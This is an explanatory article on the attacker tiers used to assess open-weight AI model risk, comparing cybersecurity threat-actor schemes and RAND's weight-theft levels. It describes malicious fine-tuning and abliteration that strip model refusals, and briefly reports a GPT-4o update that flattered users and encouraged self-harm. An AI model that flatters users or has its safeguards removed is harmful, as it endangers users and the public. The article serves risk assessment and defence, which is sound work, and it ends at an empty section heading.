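# Attacker Tiers in the Risk Assessment of Open-Weight AI Models

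## Why released weights are assessed against simulated attackers

An attacker tier is a class of simulated attacker, defined by the resources and skills that assessors assume it has. The lowest tier might be a hobbyist with a home computer, a middle tier an organized group, and the highest a state program. Developers and outside evaluators use tiers to judge how much harm people could do with an AI model after altering it. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and alter them.

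A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, often billions of them, and they determine what output it produces for a given input. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and also train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Engineers give the model new examples, or reward some answers over others, and a program adjusts the weights slightly each time. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes. Fine-tuning takes far fewer resources than training a new model, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration noted in *Public Safety* (2024). Malicious fine-tuning uses the same procedure to make a released model comply with harmful requests or to make it better at harmful tasks.

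Open-weight models now come close to the best closed ones, trailing by an average of four months since January 2026 on a capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI. According to an October 2026 report in Epoch AI's running tracker, *Open-weight models*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

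### Control ends with the download

A developer that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can check who the customers are, filter inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can do all of this only because it stands between the user and the model. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machines, where the developer can't see what happens. The developer can publish content filters alongside the weights, but a user with the weights can trivially switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

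Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases from 2025. When an April update to GPT-4o, a closed model, turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can release a repaired version, but it helps only those who choose to install it.

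Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider removing the download page a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else has stored or posted. So a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release.

Nearly everything therefore depends on what assessors learn before the weights are released, and some developers now leave time for testing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), co-written by GLM's developer, Z.AI, describes how vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before access was widened and, last of all, the full weights were released. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI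 and CAISI, which test AI models for the British and American governments, examined the model's hacking abilities in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### What a test of the released model misses

Developers of open-weight models have often reported how frequently their models refuse dangerous questions. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker has no reason to leave unchanged.

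In their own tests, the released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human experts, so the first score did not measure what the model knew. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step for open-weight releases. In this testing, assessors attack the model themselves before it is released and measure what it can then do.

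An attacker can want two different things from the weights.

Refusal removal stops a model from declining harmful requests without teaching it anything new. One popular method, abliteration, does this by editing the model's weights. Hugging Face, the main public library of models, listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, according to Michigan Public, up from about 600 in 2024.

Capability training makes the model more skilled in a dangerous field. Less than a month after the release of Evo, a model of DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cited the case in a comment to NTIA as a sign that others can readily undo a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous capability.

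Refusal removal can expose only what the model already knows, so it is less risky if the developer filtered hazardous material out of the training data. Capability training can add some of the missing knowledge, but the attacker needs suitable data, more computing power and enough expertise to tell whether the training worked. A test that simulates only refusal removal may therefore represent a hobbyist's attack fairly well, but it would be a poor guide to what a well-funded laboratory could do.

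### The modifier and the user

The person who modifies a model (the modifier) and the person who does harm with it (the user) can be different people. Suppose a programmer modifies a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, then posts it online. A fraudster who has never trained a model downloads it and uses it to write scam messages. The two may never have been in contact.

People already modify released models for malicious use. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, describes growing malicious use of uncensored language models, many of them built from legitimate ones. Casper and colleagues report that modified image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Less is known about how altered models spread. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which examined 8,608 model repositories, found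 little earlier evidence on the question.

The distinction determines whose resources an assessor counts. The modifier needs the resources to fine-tune the model, but a user needs only the means to run the finished version. Once the modified model can be redistributed, a tier that describes the modifier doesn't indicate how many people could do harm. The modifier may not even intend harm, since Wallace and colleagues note that training a model for ordinary science or cybersecurity work can also give it dangerous skills.

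### Uplift and marginal risk

A model's high score on a biology test does not by itself show that releasing it is dangerous. Researchers measure uplift, which is how much a model increases an attacker's ability to cause harm, by comparing people who have the model with similar people who do not. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only a search engine. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. A model could give a novice a great deal of uplift over a search engine and still add almost no marginal risk if an equally capable model is already free to download. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions accumulate when releases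 are judged this way, so each release can look acceptable next to the last one while the total risk climbs substantially.

Both quantities depend on who the attacker is. An experienced virologist may learn little from a model that would greatly expand what a novice can do. An organization that could train an equally good model itself gains little from the release beyond convenience. The release can therefore make little difference to the attacker who is most dangerous in absolute terms.

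### What a tier has to specify

"Worst case" always means the worst that a particular attacker could manage. Tse and colleagues write that ordinary testing gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behavior, and that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound. The upper bound holds only against attackers no better equipped than the assessors, since someone with more money or better data might get further. A test with a large budget also does not show what a hobbyist could do in a weekend.

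Small choices in test design reflect assumptions about the attacker. For example, an assessor may count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in five tries, or once in a hundred. Zhang asks which threshold better matches the time and money a given attacker can sustain, and cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which larger computing budgets were associated with higher success rates on hacking tasks. If two laboratories make these choices differently, their results may not be comparable, even if they seem to measure the same risk.

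Published safety policies often describe the attacker with undefined labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". The AI company Magic's 2024 policy is more precise, describing a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate who works for three months and spends $1 million on computing. It does not specify whether the undergraduate has helpers or where the training data would come from.

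A full definition has eight parts.

| What the tier specifies | What it changes in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Money | How much computing, data and outside help the attacker can buy |
| Time | Whether the attacker can learn the field, repeat failed runs and wait for a good moment |
| Staff | Whether people can divide the work and keep it going over many sessions |
| Machine-learning skill | Whether the attacker only writes prompts, builds tools around the model or changes the weights |
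| Skill in the field of harm | How much of the task the model has to supply |
| Data | Whether the attacker can find or make the examples that capability training needs |
| Computing infrastructure | Which machines the attacker already has, and whether someone else could cut off access |
| Intent | Which harm the attacker pursues, and how much trouble the attacker will take over it |

Several of these are easy to confuse. Infrastructure covers what an attacker already controls, while money determines what else they could acquire. A person can be excellent at training models and know no biology, or the reverse. Data should be listed separately because money can't always buy it. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

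Intent is hard to grade because it does not rise in steps as a budget does. Zhang's scheme, which is based on what attackers are able to do, has no scale for it. But an assessor who leaves intent out has no basis for choosing which dangerous skill to train. Intent also affects how many people would try to remove a model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack either the skill or the incentive to do so, and are concerned about the highly motivated few.

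### One scale or several

There are two ways to turn such a list into tiers. One is a single ranked scale, where each level specifies all of an attacker's resources together. The five operational-capacity levels that the research organization RAND published in 2024 work like this, with more people, money and time at each higher level. An assessor can then report briefly that a model seems acceptable against every attacker up to the third level, and readers know roughly what that covers.

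Ranking attackers on a single scale assumes that their resources rise together, but in real attackers they often do not. Zhang rates each resource on its own scale and gives two invented examples. One is a radicalized microbiologist who works alone for months with access to a university laboratory, very little money and only modest skill with AI. The other is a gang of five criminals who have money and can build software around a model, but know little about their target and want a quick return. Both might rate as "moderately capable" on a single scale. Yet the microbiologist mostly needs help with planning, and a fair test would use trained biologists as stand-ins. The gang needs knowledge about its target, so the test should check whether the model can supply it over several sessions.

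Zhang's six separate scales, five with five steps and one with four, allow 12,500 different attacker profiles, more than any laboratory can simulate. Most pairs of profiles also can't be ranked against each other. For example, the microbiologist has more knowledge than the gang but less money. An assessor who rates every resource separately therefore still has to pick a handful of attackers and defend the choice.

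## How cybersecurity sorted threat actors before AI

Security specialists were classifying attackers before AI developers needed to. They write threat-actor profiles, which are structured descriptions of an attacker's type, motive, skill and resources. Some profiling schemes help defenders share reports about attackers they have encountered. Others help evaluators decide how strong an attacker a product should withstand. AI assessors have borrowed from both, but a scheme that suits one job can suit the other badly, because defenders mainly need terms their colleagues will recognize, while evaluators need clear boundaries between levels.

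### STIX, a shared vocabulary for threat reports

A company that investigates a break-in can warn others about the attacker in a shared format that their software can process automatically. The standard format is Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX). *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), a draft update from OASIS, the standards body responsible for the format, contains several lists of terms for describing a threat actor.

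The list of types has 13 terms: activist, competitor, crime syndicate, criminal, hacker, accidental insider, disgruntled insider, nation-state, private-sector, sensationalist, spy, terrorist and unknown. Some describe a motive and others a relationship to the victim, so an analyst can apply more than one to the same person. The terms reveal little about ability. A hacker, for instance, tends to break into networks for the thrill or the challenge, and may use advanced skills or simple scripts downloaded from the internet.

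OASIS keeps motive, role, skill and resources in separate lists. The roles include malware author, infrastructure operator, sponsor and agent (the person who carries out the attack). An older list, STIX's *ThreatActorTypeVocab-1.0*, instead split criminals by trade, with separate types for malware developers, spam services and money-laundering networks. A separate list of roles lets an analyst record that one actor wrote a tool and another used it. Assessors of AI models need to make the same distinction between the actor who modifies a model and the actor who uses it.

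Skill, which OASIS calls sophistication, has seven levels.

| Level | What the actor can do |
|---|---|
| None | Run tools without understanding them, but not launch a targeted attack |
| Minimal | Use well-known scripts against known weaknesses, relying on others for tools and planning |
| Intermediate | Use existing toolkits proficiently, plan an attack and make small changes to the tools |
| Advanced | Build new tools for publicly known vulnerabilities, relying on others to find the vulnerabilities |
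| Expert | Attack unknown vulnerabilities and write tools from scratch |
| Innovator | Discover new vulnerabilities and invent attack techniques, typically in a well-funded professional team |
| Strategic | Plant vulnerabilities in commercial products during design or manufacture, or tamper with them in the supply chain, as a state actor |

Several of these boundaries depend on evidence an investigator can look for. The main difference between "advanced" and "expert" attackers is whether they can exploit a flaw that nobody has made public. But the evidence can mislead, because an intruder who bought such an exploit might leave the same traces as one who discovered the flaw.

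OASIS defines six levels of attacker resources: individual, club, contest, team, organization and government. A club is a group of volunteers that persists for years, such as activists who trade tips on a blog. A contest is a short-lived effort that ends when the participants achieve a single goal. A team has a leader and a specific purpose, while an organization is larger and better resourced, typically a company or crime syndicate working in several regions. OASIS gives no budgets or head counts for these levels. They also don't rise in every respect, since a contest ranks above a club but doesn't last as long.

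Skill and resources are separate because a brilliant attacker may have very little money, while someone with minimal skill may have the resources of a crime ring. But the top two skill levels also imply resources. An innovator is typically well funded and works in a team, and a strategic actor is a state. An analyst therefore has to ignore part of the definition to describe an attacker with little money who works alone but has an innovator's technical ability.

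This matters less in a threat report than in a measurement. OASIS wrote the lists so that organizations would use the same word for the same thing, instead of one writing "Energy" and another "Energy Sector". The lists for actor type, skill and resources are open, meaning that analysts may use their own term if none of the suggested ones fits. By contrast, the list for recording how far an analyst agrees with someone else's report is closed and explicitly ordered, and its five terms can stand for the numbers 1 to 5.

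Skill and resources have no such numbers. An analyst can't calculate how much more dangerous an expert is than an advanced attacker, or combine a skill level with a resource level to get an overall grade. RAND nevertheless drew on STIX for its operational-capacity levels in 2024. Established cybersecurity frameworks also describe behavior that defenders have already observed, as Zhang notes, while someone assessing an unreleased model has to imagine the attacker.

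### NIST's scales for capability and intent

NIST, the US standards agency, published its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* in 2012 to help organizations decide which threats to prepare for. The guide divides adversaries into individuals, groups, organizations and nation-states. Individuals may be outsiders or insiders with various degrees of access, and groups may be ad hoc or established. The assessor rates each adversary's capability, intent and targeting (how closely it studies and pursues a particular victim) on scales from very low to very high.

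An adversary at the bottom of the capability scale has very limited resources, expertise and opportunities to support a successful attack. A moderately capable adversary has enough of all three to support several successful attacks. An adversary at the top is well resourced, has very sophisticated expertise and can create opportunities for continuous and coordinated attacks.

Resources, expertise and opportunity rise together on this scale, so an assessor would struggle to place the microbiologist in Zhang's example, who knows a great deal but has hardly any money. The definitions also use words such as "limited", "moderate" and "significant" without giving amounts, so two assessors could agree on every fact about a gang and still rate it differently.

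The scales have numbers, but these add little precision. On the scale from 0 to 100, very low covers 0 to 4, low 5 to 20, moderate 21 to 79, high 80 to 95 and very high 96 to 100, so more than half of the possible scores are moderate. NIST calls this kind of assessment semi-quantitative and defines it as using numbers whose meanings do not carry over to other contexts. A 60 from one agency may not mean the same as a 60 from another, and organizations may adapt the scales to their own circumstances.

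Intent does not divide easily into levels. The intent scale combines how much damage adversaries want to do with how much they care about being caught. An adversary at the very low level wants to disrupt or deface computer systems and is unconcerned about detection. Those at the moderate and high levels have more serious aims and try harder to stay hidden, while one at the very high level worries about exposure only where it would interfere with its goal. A vandal who wants only to deface a website but works hard to avoid detection fits none of the five levels.

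These ratings affect which attacks an organization prepares for. NIST allows assessors to drop a type of attack from consideration if they have identified no adversary capable of it. An organization that underestimates an adversary may therefore stop preparing for an attack that the adversary can carry out.

### Attack potential as a sum

Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of computer products, uses a points system. Evaluators look for a weakness in the product and estimate what an attacker would need to exploit it. This estimate is the weakness's attack potential. *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) lists its five components as elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. Evaluators score each component, giving more points for a more demanding attack, and add up the scores.

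GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body for secure devices, gives point ranges for four of these. Time runs from 1 point for less than a week to 19 for more than six months. Expertise runs from 0 for a layperson to 8 for several experts. Knowledge of the product runs from 0 for public information to 11 for critical information, and opportunity from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access.

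Suppose a product has two weaknesses. A layperson could exploit the first using only public information, but it would take more than six months. The second would take less than a week to exploit, but only for a team of experts with critical inside information. Both attacks allow unlimited access to the product.

| Component | Slow attack by a layperson | Fast attack by experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time | 19 | 1 |
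| Expertise | 0 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 11 |
| Opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Total before equipment | 19 | 20 |

The totals are almost equal, although the attackers have very little in common. Adding points assumes that an attacker can make up for a lack of one resource with more of another, which is sometimes true. A patient amateur may eventually learn what an expert already knows, but patience may not be enough to get a secret design document. The total also doesn't show what a defender might do about each attack. Changing the product every few months might stop the amateur but not the experts, who would finish within a week.

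The score applies to an attack on a particular weakness, and the same person might find one product easy to break and another impossible. Developers can still use the measure to describe attackers. As Ruiz Gualda explains, they state the attack potential they assume an attacker has, and evaluators test whether the product resists an attacker of that strength.

The totals correspond to five levels of attack potential, which FMV, the Swedish certification body, lists as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. The chosen level limits which attacks evaluators consider. At the second of the standard's five grades of vulnerability testing, for example, a product has to resist an attacker with Basic potential. Evaluators also report remaining weaknesses that would take Enhanced-Basic potential to exploit, but they don't consider attacks that would require Moderate potential or more.

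The grade also affects how widely evaluators search for known attacks. Under Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), evaluators working at the lower two grades need the knowledge available from security mailing lists and published bulletins. From the third grade upward, they must also search conference proceedings and university theses. Assessors of AI models could similarly use only popular published methods for altering a model when testing what a hobbyist could do, and draw on the research literature when testing what a stronger attacker could do.

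### Discovering an attack and repeating it

With smartcards, the chip cards used for payment and identification, one person may spend months finding an attack that others can then copy in minutes. The same problem arises with open-weight models. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) therefore has evaluators score discovery and exploitation separately and then add the scores. The distinction matters, for example, when someone publishes a script for the attack online.

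GlobalPlatform's figures for smartcards show how this works. Suppose a team of experts, using only public information, needs more than four months to discover an attack. That discovery scores 6 points for time and 7 for expertise. If every repetition also took experts more than four months, exploitation would add 10 for time and 6 for expertise, for a total of 29 before access and equipment. If the team instead publishes a script that lets a layperson repeat the attack within a day, exploitation adds only 3 points, all for time, and the total falls to 16.

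The lower total reflects the greater danger, but 13 of the 16 points still represent work that only the original team had to do. For anyone who downloads the script, the attack rates only 3. The same would be true of a modified open-weight model after redistribution. A combined score would be reasonable for the modifier but much too high for the users, so an assessor would do better to report the two numbers separately.

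GlobalPlatform notes that smartcards are often difficult or impossible to update, whereas connected devices often receive regular patches. A downloaded model is more like a smartcard in this respect.

### How organized is an "organized group"?

Many schemes have a middle level for attackers between individuals and states. In STIX this might be a team or an organization, and in NIST's guide an established group. Research on cybercrime gives some idea of who belongs there, but it mostly concerns people who want money, so it is weaker evidence about terrorist groups or anyone trying to build a biological weapon.

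*Inside the Halls of a Cybercrime Business*, Sancho and Fuentes's study for the security company Trend Micro, sorts criminal groups into three sizes and gives an example of each.

| Size | Staff and affiliates | Annual revenue | Management layers | Example and estimated annual revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Small | 1–5 | Under $500,000 | 1 | Scan4You, $180,000 |
| Midsize | 6–49 | Up to $50 million | 2 | MaxiDed, $925,000 |
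| Large | 50 or more | $50 million or more | 3 | Conti, $75 million or more |

Scan4You let criminals check whether antivirus software would detect their malware. Two partners ran it, one of whom had a day job as a software developer. MaxiDed rented servers to customers including operators of botnets and spam campaigns. Internal messages from Conti, a ransomware group, became public in February 2022 and showed that it had about 350 workers, a monthly payroll of around $165,000, two physical offices and a seven-person human resources department.

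Sancho and Fuentes find that most groups are very small and only a few are large. They acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal, and they based the size limits on their own observations. The boundaries are uncertain even for their example of a small group, Scan4You. It had two partners and at least five resellers, so it is too big for the small category if the resellers count as affiliates.

An assessor who gives an "organized group" a single budget therefore has to choose between very different organizations. The $1 million for computing in Magic's policy is more than five times what Scan4You took in over a year, but Conti took in that much in about five days. Revenue is also only a rough guide to what a group could spend on an attack, since most of it may go to wages, partners or the owners.

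A larger group doesn't necessarily have more technical skill. Sancho and Fuentes caution that financial figures alone can't establish a link between a group's output and its sophistication. Two people ran Scan4You, a specialist service with at least 30,000 registered accounts. Size can also be a weakness, because large groups have more trouble with internal politics, poor performers and mistrust, and a leak can do them more damage than losing their servers. After Conti declared support for Russia in the war with Ukraine, a pro-Ukrainian researcher released the group's messages.

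Criminals can also get help without hiring anyone. *The Cybercrime Industry*, by Lusthaus, draws on seven years of fieldwork in 20 countries and interviews with almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former cybercriminals. It describes an industry with a clear division of labor. Some people write code, while others break into systems, sell stolen data or turn the proceeds into cash. Turning the proceeds into cash can require almost no technical ability. These criminals meet through online marketplaces with hundreds or sometimes thousands of members, and judge whom to trust by reputation.

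A group may be able to do more than its members' own skills suggest. For example, a gang with no machine-learning skill might hire someone to alter a model. An assessor who defines the middle tier by the skills of a group's members should also specify what the group can buy, and whether a seller with the right skills exists.

The word "organized" has another meaning in research on crime. Lusthaus cites the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between organized crime and crime that is organized. Burglars who divide up their work are committing crime that is organized. They become organized crime when they try to control a territory and force rivals to join them or leave. For testing a model, the division of work matters much more than control over rivals, so a small partnership without territory could still belong in the middle tier.

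Criminals sometimes use methods that profiling schemes associate with states. In 2021 the ransomware group REvil attacked Kaseya, a software supplier that sent updates to many organizations. Lusthaus recounts that the group used the update system to deliver ransomware. In STIX, supply-chain attacks are a defining feature of the strategic level, which covers only state actors. An assessor who assigned such attacks only to the state tier would have underestimated REvil.

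## RAND's five operational-capacity levels, 2024

Unlike STIX and NIST's guide, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gives each level of attacker a budget, a number of staff and a length of time. RAND wrote it to help AI companies protect the weights of their most advanced models from theft. Some companies had already published policies promising tighter security for more dangerous models, often naming the kind of attacker the security should stop. RAND worried that, without a common reference, companies could reach very different conclusions about what it takes to stop the same attacker.

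Its scale has five operational-capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. The budgets are maximums for a single operation.

| Level and title | Staff | Skill | Time | Budget | Existing infrastructure | Access |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|---|---|
| OC1: Amateur attempts | 1 | Limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2: Professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | None |
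| OC3: Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Experienced information-security professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure | None for outside groups. Insiders have significant access but far less money and expertise |
| OC4: Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | One year | $10 million | Vast | State resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
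| OC5: Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | Expertise in the same fields, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level, developed over decades | The same state resources, plus access developed over decades |

OC1 covers many hobbyist hackers, and OC2 covers many professionals who work alone. OC3 covers many famous criminal groups, along with well-resourced terrorist organizations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies operate at OC4. OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority.

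### How the scale works

The levels describe operations, so the same attacker can appear at several of them. An operation by a capable hacker group is OC2 if the target is a low priority, and even an experienced hacker's operation is OC1 if it sends the same attack to everyone. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study, compared OC4 operations to a country's army and OC5 operations to its special forces in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*).

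Each level includes everything that attackers at the lower levels can do. RAND describes the levels as thresholds on a continuum and tells readers to choose the one that best fits a given operation. The titles are only examples, and a level's definition overrides its title. If one member of a crime syndicate spends three weeks and $8,000 on an attack, the attack is OC2, even though "cybercrime syndicates" appears in the title of OC3.

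The increase in resources from one level to the next varies. The maximum budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. Staff numbers stay at one for the first two levels and then rise tenfold at each level. An OC4 operation has more people, more time and state backing compared with an OC3 operation, but the same maximum budget per person, $100,000.

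The hundredfold steps also leave wide gaps. An operation with three people and $60,000 has six times the maximum budget for OC2 but only 6 percent of the maximum for OC3. An assessor who treats the budgets as strict limits would put it at OC3. Many criminal groups may fall into this gap, because Sancho and Fuentes found that most are very small. At the higher levels, an $11 million operation would be grouped with a $1 billion one. RAND says it consulted experts on the levels, but the chapter that defines them gives no data to support the dollar amounts and does not explain the uneven steps.

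RAND acknowledges that attackers vary separately in money, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure, some of which STIX records in separate lists. RAND combined them into one scale to allow rough comparisons, and defined each level in detail so that readers could adjust for an attacker who doesn't fit. A highly skilled hacker with no money still has no obvious place on the scale, but an assessor who places that hacker at OC2 can say which parts of the definition don't apply.

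### Scoring 38 ways to steal a model

RAND then estimated what attackers at each level could do. It listed 38 attack methods, including tricking employees, exploiting outdated software, bribery, wiretapping and armed break-ins. Most had already worked in real attacks on computer systems. RAND included a few others because experts considered them likely to emerge soon or knew of cases that were not public.

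RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, including eight who worked in security. Four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies. Six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent figures in the security industry, and two specialized in insider threats. RAND lists no specialists in terrorism or organized crime, although OC3 includes groups of both kinds.

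The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each level of attacker. RAND then showed them provisional scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. A score that nobody challenged may therefore reflect broad agreement, or few experts may have examined it. Because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, RAND describes the final scores as a rough center of opinion, not a mathematical average.

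A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. The table shows five of the 38 methods. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Social engineering (deceiving employees) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
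| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired by the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An OC1 attacker scores above 1 on 10 of the 38 methods. The number rises to 15 at OC2, 29 at OC3, 37 at OC4 and all 38 at OC5. The biggest increase is from OC2 to OC3, where the number of feasible methods nearly doubles. At the highest levels, attackers gain mainly in reliability. An OC5 operation has more than an 80 percent chance of success with 20 of the methods, compared with 9 at OC4 and 2 at OC3.

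RAND's scores estimate the chance that a single attempt succeeds against an average technology company with basic security. An attempt counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so the scores are not the chances of stealing a model, which might require combining several methods. A method that usually fails can still be dangerous if many people try it. If 20 amateurs each have an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 percent. The levels don't include an estimate of the number of attackers, so an assessor has to supply one.

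RAND used the scores to decide what companies should do. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers at the operational-capacity level with the same number. A defense against a method generally first appears at the lowest level where the attackers score above 1 on that method. Companies need two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5.

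Experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks a year, so they know fairly well what these attackers can do. There are fewer known cases at OC3, and at the highest levels the uncertainty is "huge". Some experts thought standard industry practices would stop even the most capable states, while others thought nothing physically possible would. Nevo considers the first view clearly wrong, given how many well-defended organizations states have broken into. He thinks the second is slightly overstated, because states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them.

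Experts disagreed relatively little about ordinary hacking, but a great deal about physical break-ins, supply-chain attacks and the use of human agents. RAND found that most experts considered the feasibility of attacks specific to AI systems very uncertain.

The scores also go out of date faster than the definitions. RAND meant them as estimates for 2024 and marked seven methods as likely to change very quickly, including all five that are specific to AI. It didn't mark the exploitation of flaws that are public but not yet fully fixed, on which amateurs scored 2. But in October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had produced attacks on Firefox before fixes had reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, about the whole budget of an OC1 operation. An attacker with the same staff and money may now be able to do considerably more than RAND's experts assumed.

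### Why insiders are at OC3

OC3 includes both a team of ten experienced hackers with $1 million and a single employee with hardly any money to spend on an attack. The employee might be a senior researcher who knows little about hacking but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND acknowledges that this makes OC3 more varied than the other levels.

RAND grouped the insider employee and the hackers together because protecting a model from either takes a comparable investment. Nevo explained to Rodriguez and Harris that both can get past a company's first line of defense, since the employee is already inside and the hackers can use zero-days. A company therefore needs further barriers behind the first. The defenses against the two overlap only partly, so RAND included everything needed against each of them in SL3.

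This makes sense for a company that has to stop both kinds of attacker, but OC3 doesn't describe either kind well. For each method, RAND scored the most capable attacker within the level, so an attacker with all of OC3's scores would combine the abilities of several people who might never work together. The 4 for bribery, for example, presumably describes a criminal group, since an employee who can already reach the weights doesn't need to bribe anyone.

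The grouping also complicates the rule that each level includes everything below it. A disgruntled researcher ranks above an OC2 professional hacker, although the hacker may have far more skill and money. OC4 operations must also be able to do whatever an insider can. An intelligence agency could plausibly do this by recruiting an employee or getting its own agent hired, but that takes time and may fail, whereas an insider already has access.

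RAND nevertheless had good reason to give insiders a prominent place. Its experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a simple calculation to show why. Suppose a company gives 50 employees full access to its weights and is 98 percent confident in each. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. Real employees may be more trustworthy, or may influence one another, but the example shows how quickly small doubts add up. SL2 doesn't address insiders at all, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

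### What a state's budget leaves out

A state may spend little on an operation because it has already paid for the tools. RAND suggests that an exploit for breaking into a computer through the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that keeps a stock of exploits can use the same one repeatedly. If it used a $500,000 exploit in 100 operations, the average cost would be $5,000 per operation, which is within the budget for OC2. The extra cost of using the exploit one more time would be lower still.

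*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) cites market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day. The most expensive would therefore cost more than twice the budget of an OC3 operation. But exploits can stay useful for years. The paper also cites an earlier RAND study, which found that an average of 6.9 years passed between an exploit developer first detecting a zero-day and someone else publicly disclosing it. A state that bought one years ago could use it again for almost nothing, though each attack gives defenders another chance to notice the flaw and fix it.

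States can also get tools without buying them. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that China requires any researcher or organization with a presence in the country to report software flaws to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. The cost of these flaws wouldn't appear in any operation's budget.

RAND's definitions partly allow for this. The budget covers only the specific operation, and each definition describes existing infrastructure separately. An OC4 operation has $10 million to spend as well as vast infrastructure that someone else has already paid for. The budgets are therefore misleading when quoted alone, because a criminal group that raised $10 million could not do everything an intelligence agency can do with the same amount.

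The $1 billion maximum at OC5 is large even for a state. RAND cites estimates that put North Korea's investment in hacking at $400 million to $800 million, so a single operation at the maximum could cost more than all of it. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, so a billion-dollar operation would be a major commitment even for the United States, although it could spread the cost over several years.

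RAND also thinks its scores may underestimate states because many of the national-security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. To limit the problem, RAND disregarded any expert's score that the evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that criminal groups couldn't carry out a type of attack they had already carried out several times. This works much better against scores that are too low than against scores that are too high, because a lack of known cases can't show that a secretive attacker is incapable of something. The scores for OC4 and OC5, where there are the fewest public cases, depend heavily on which experts RAND asked.

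### A scale built for theft

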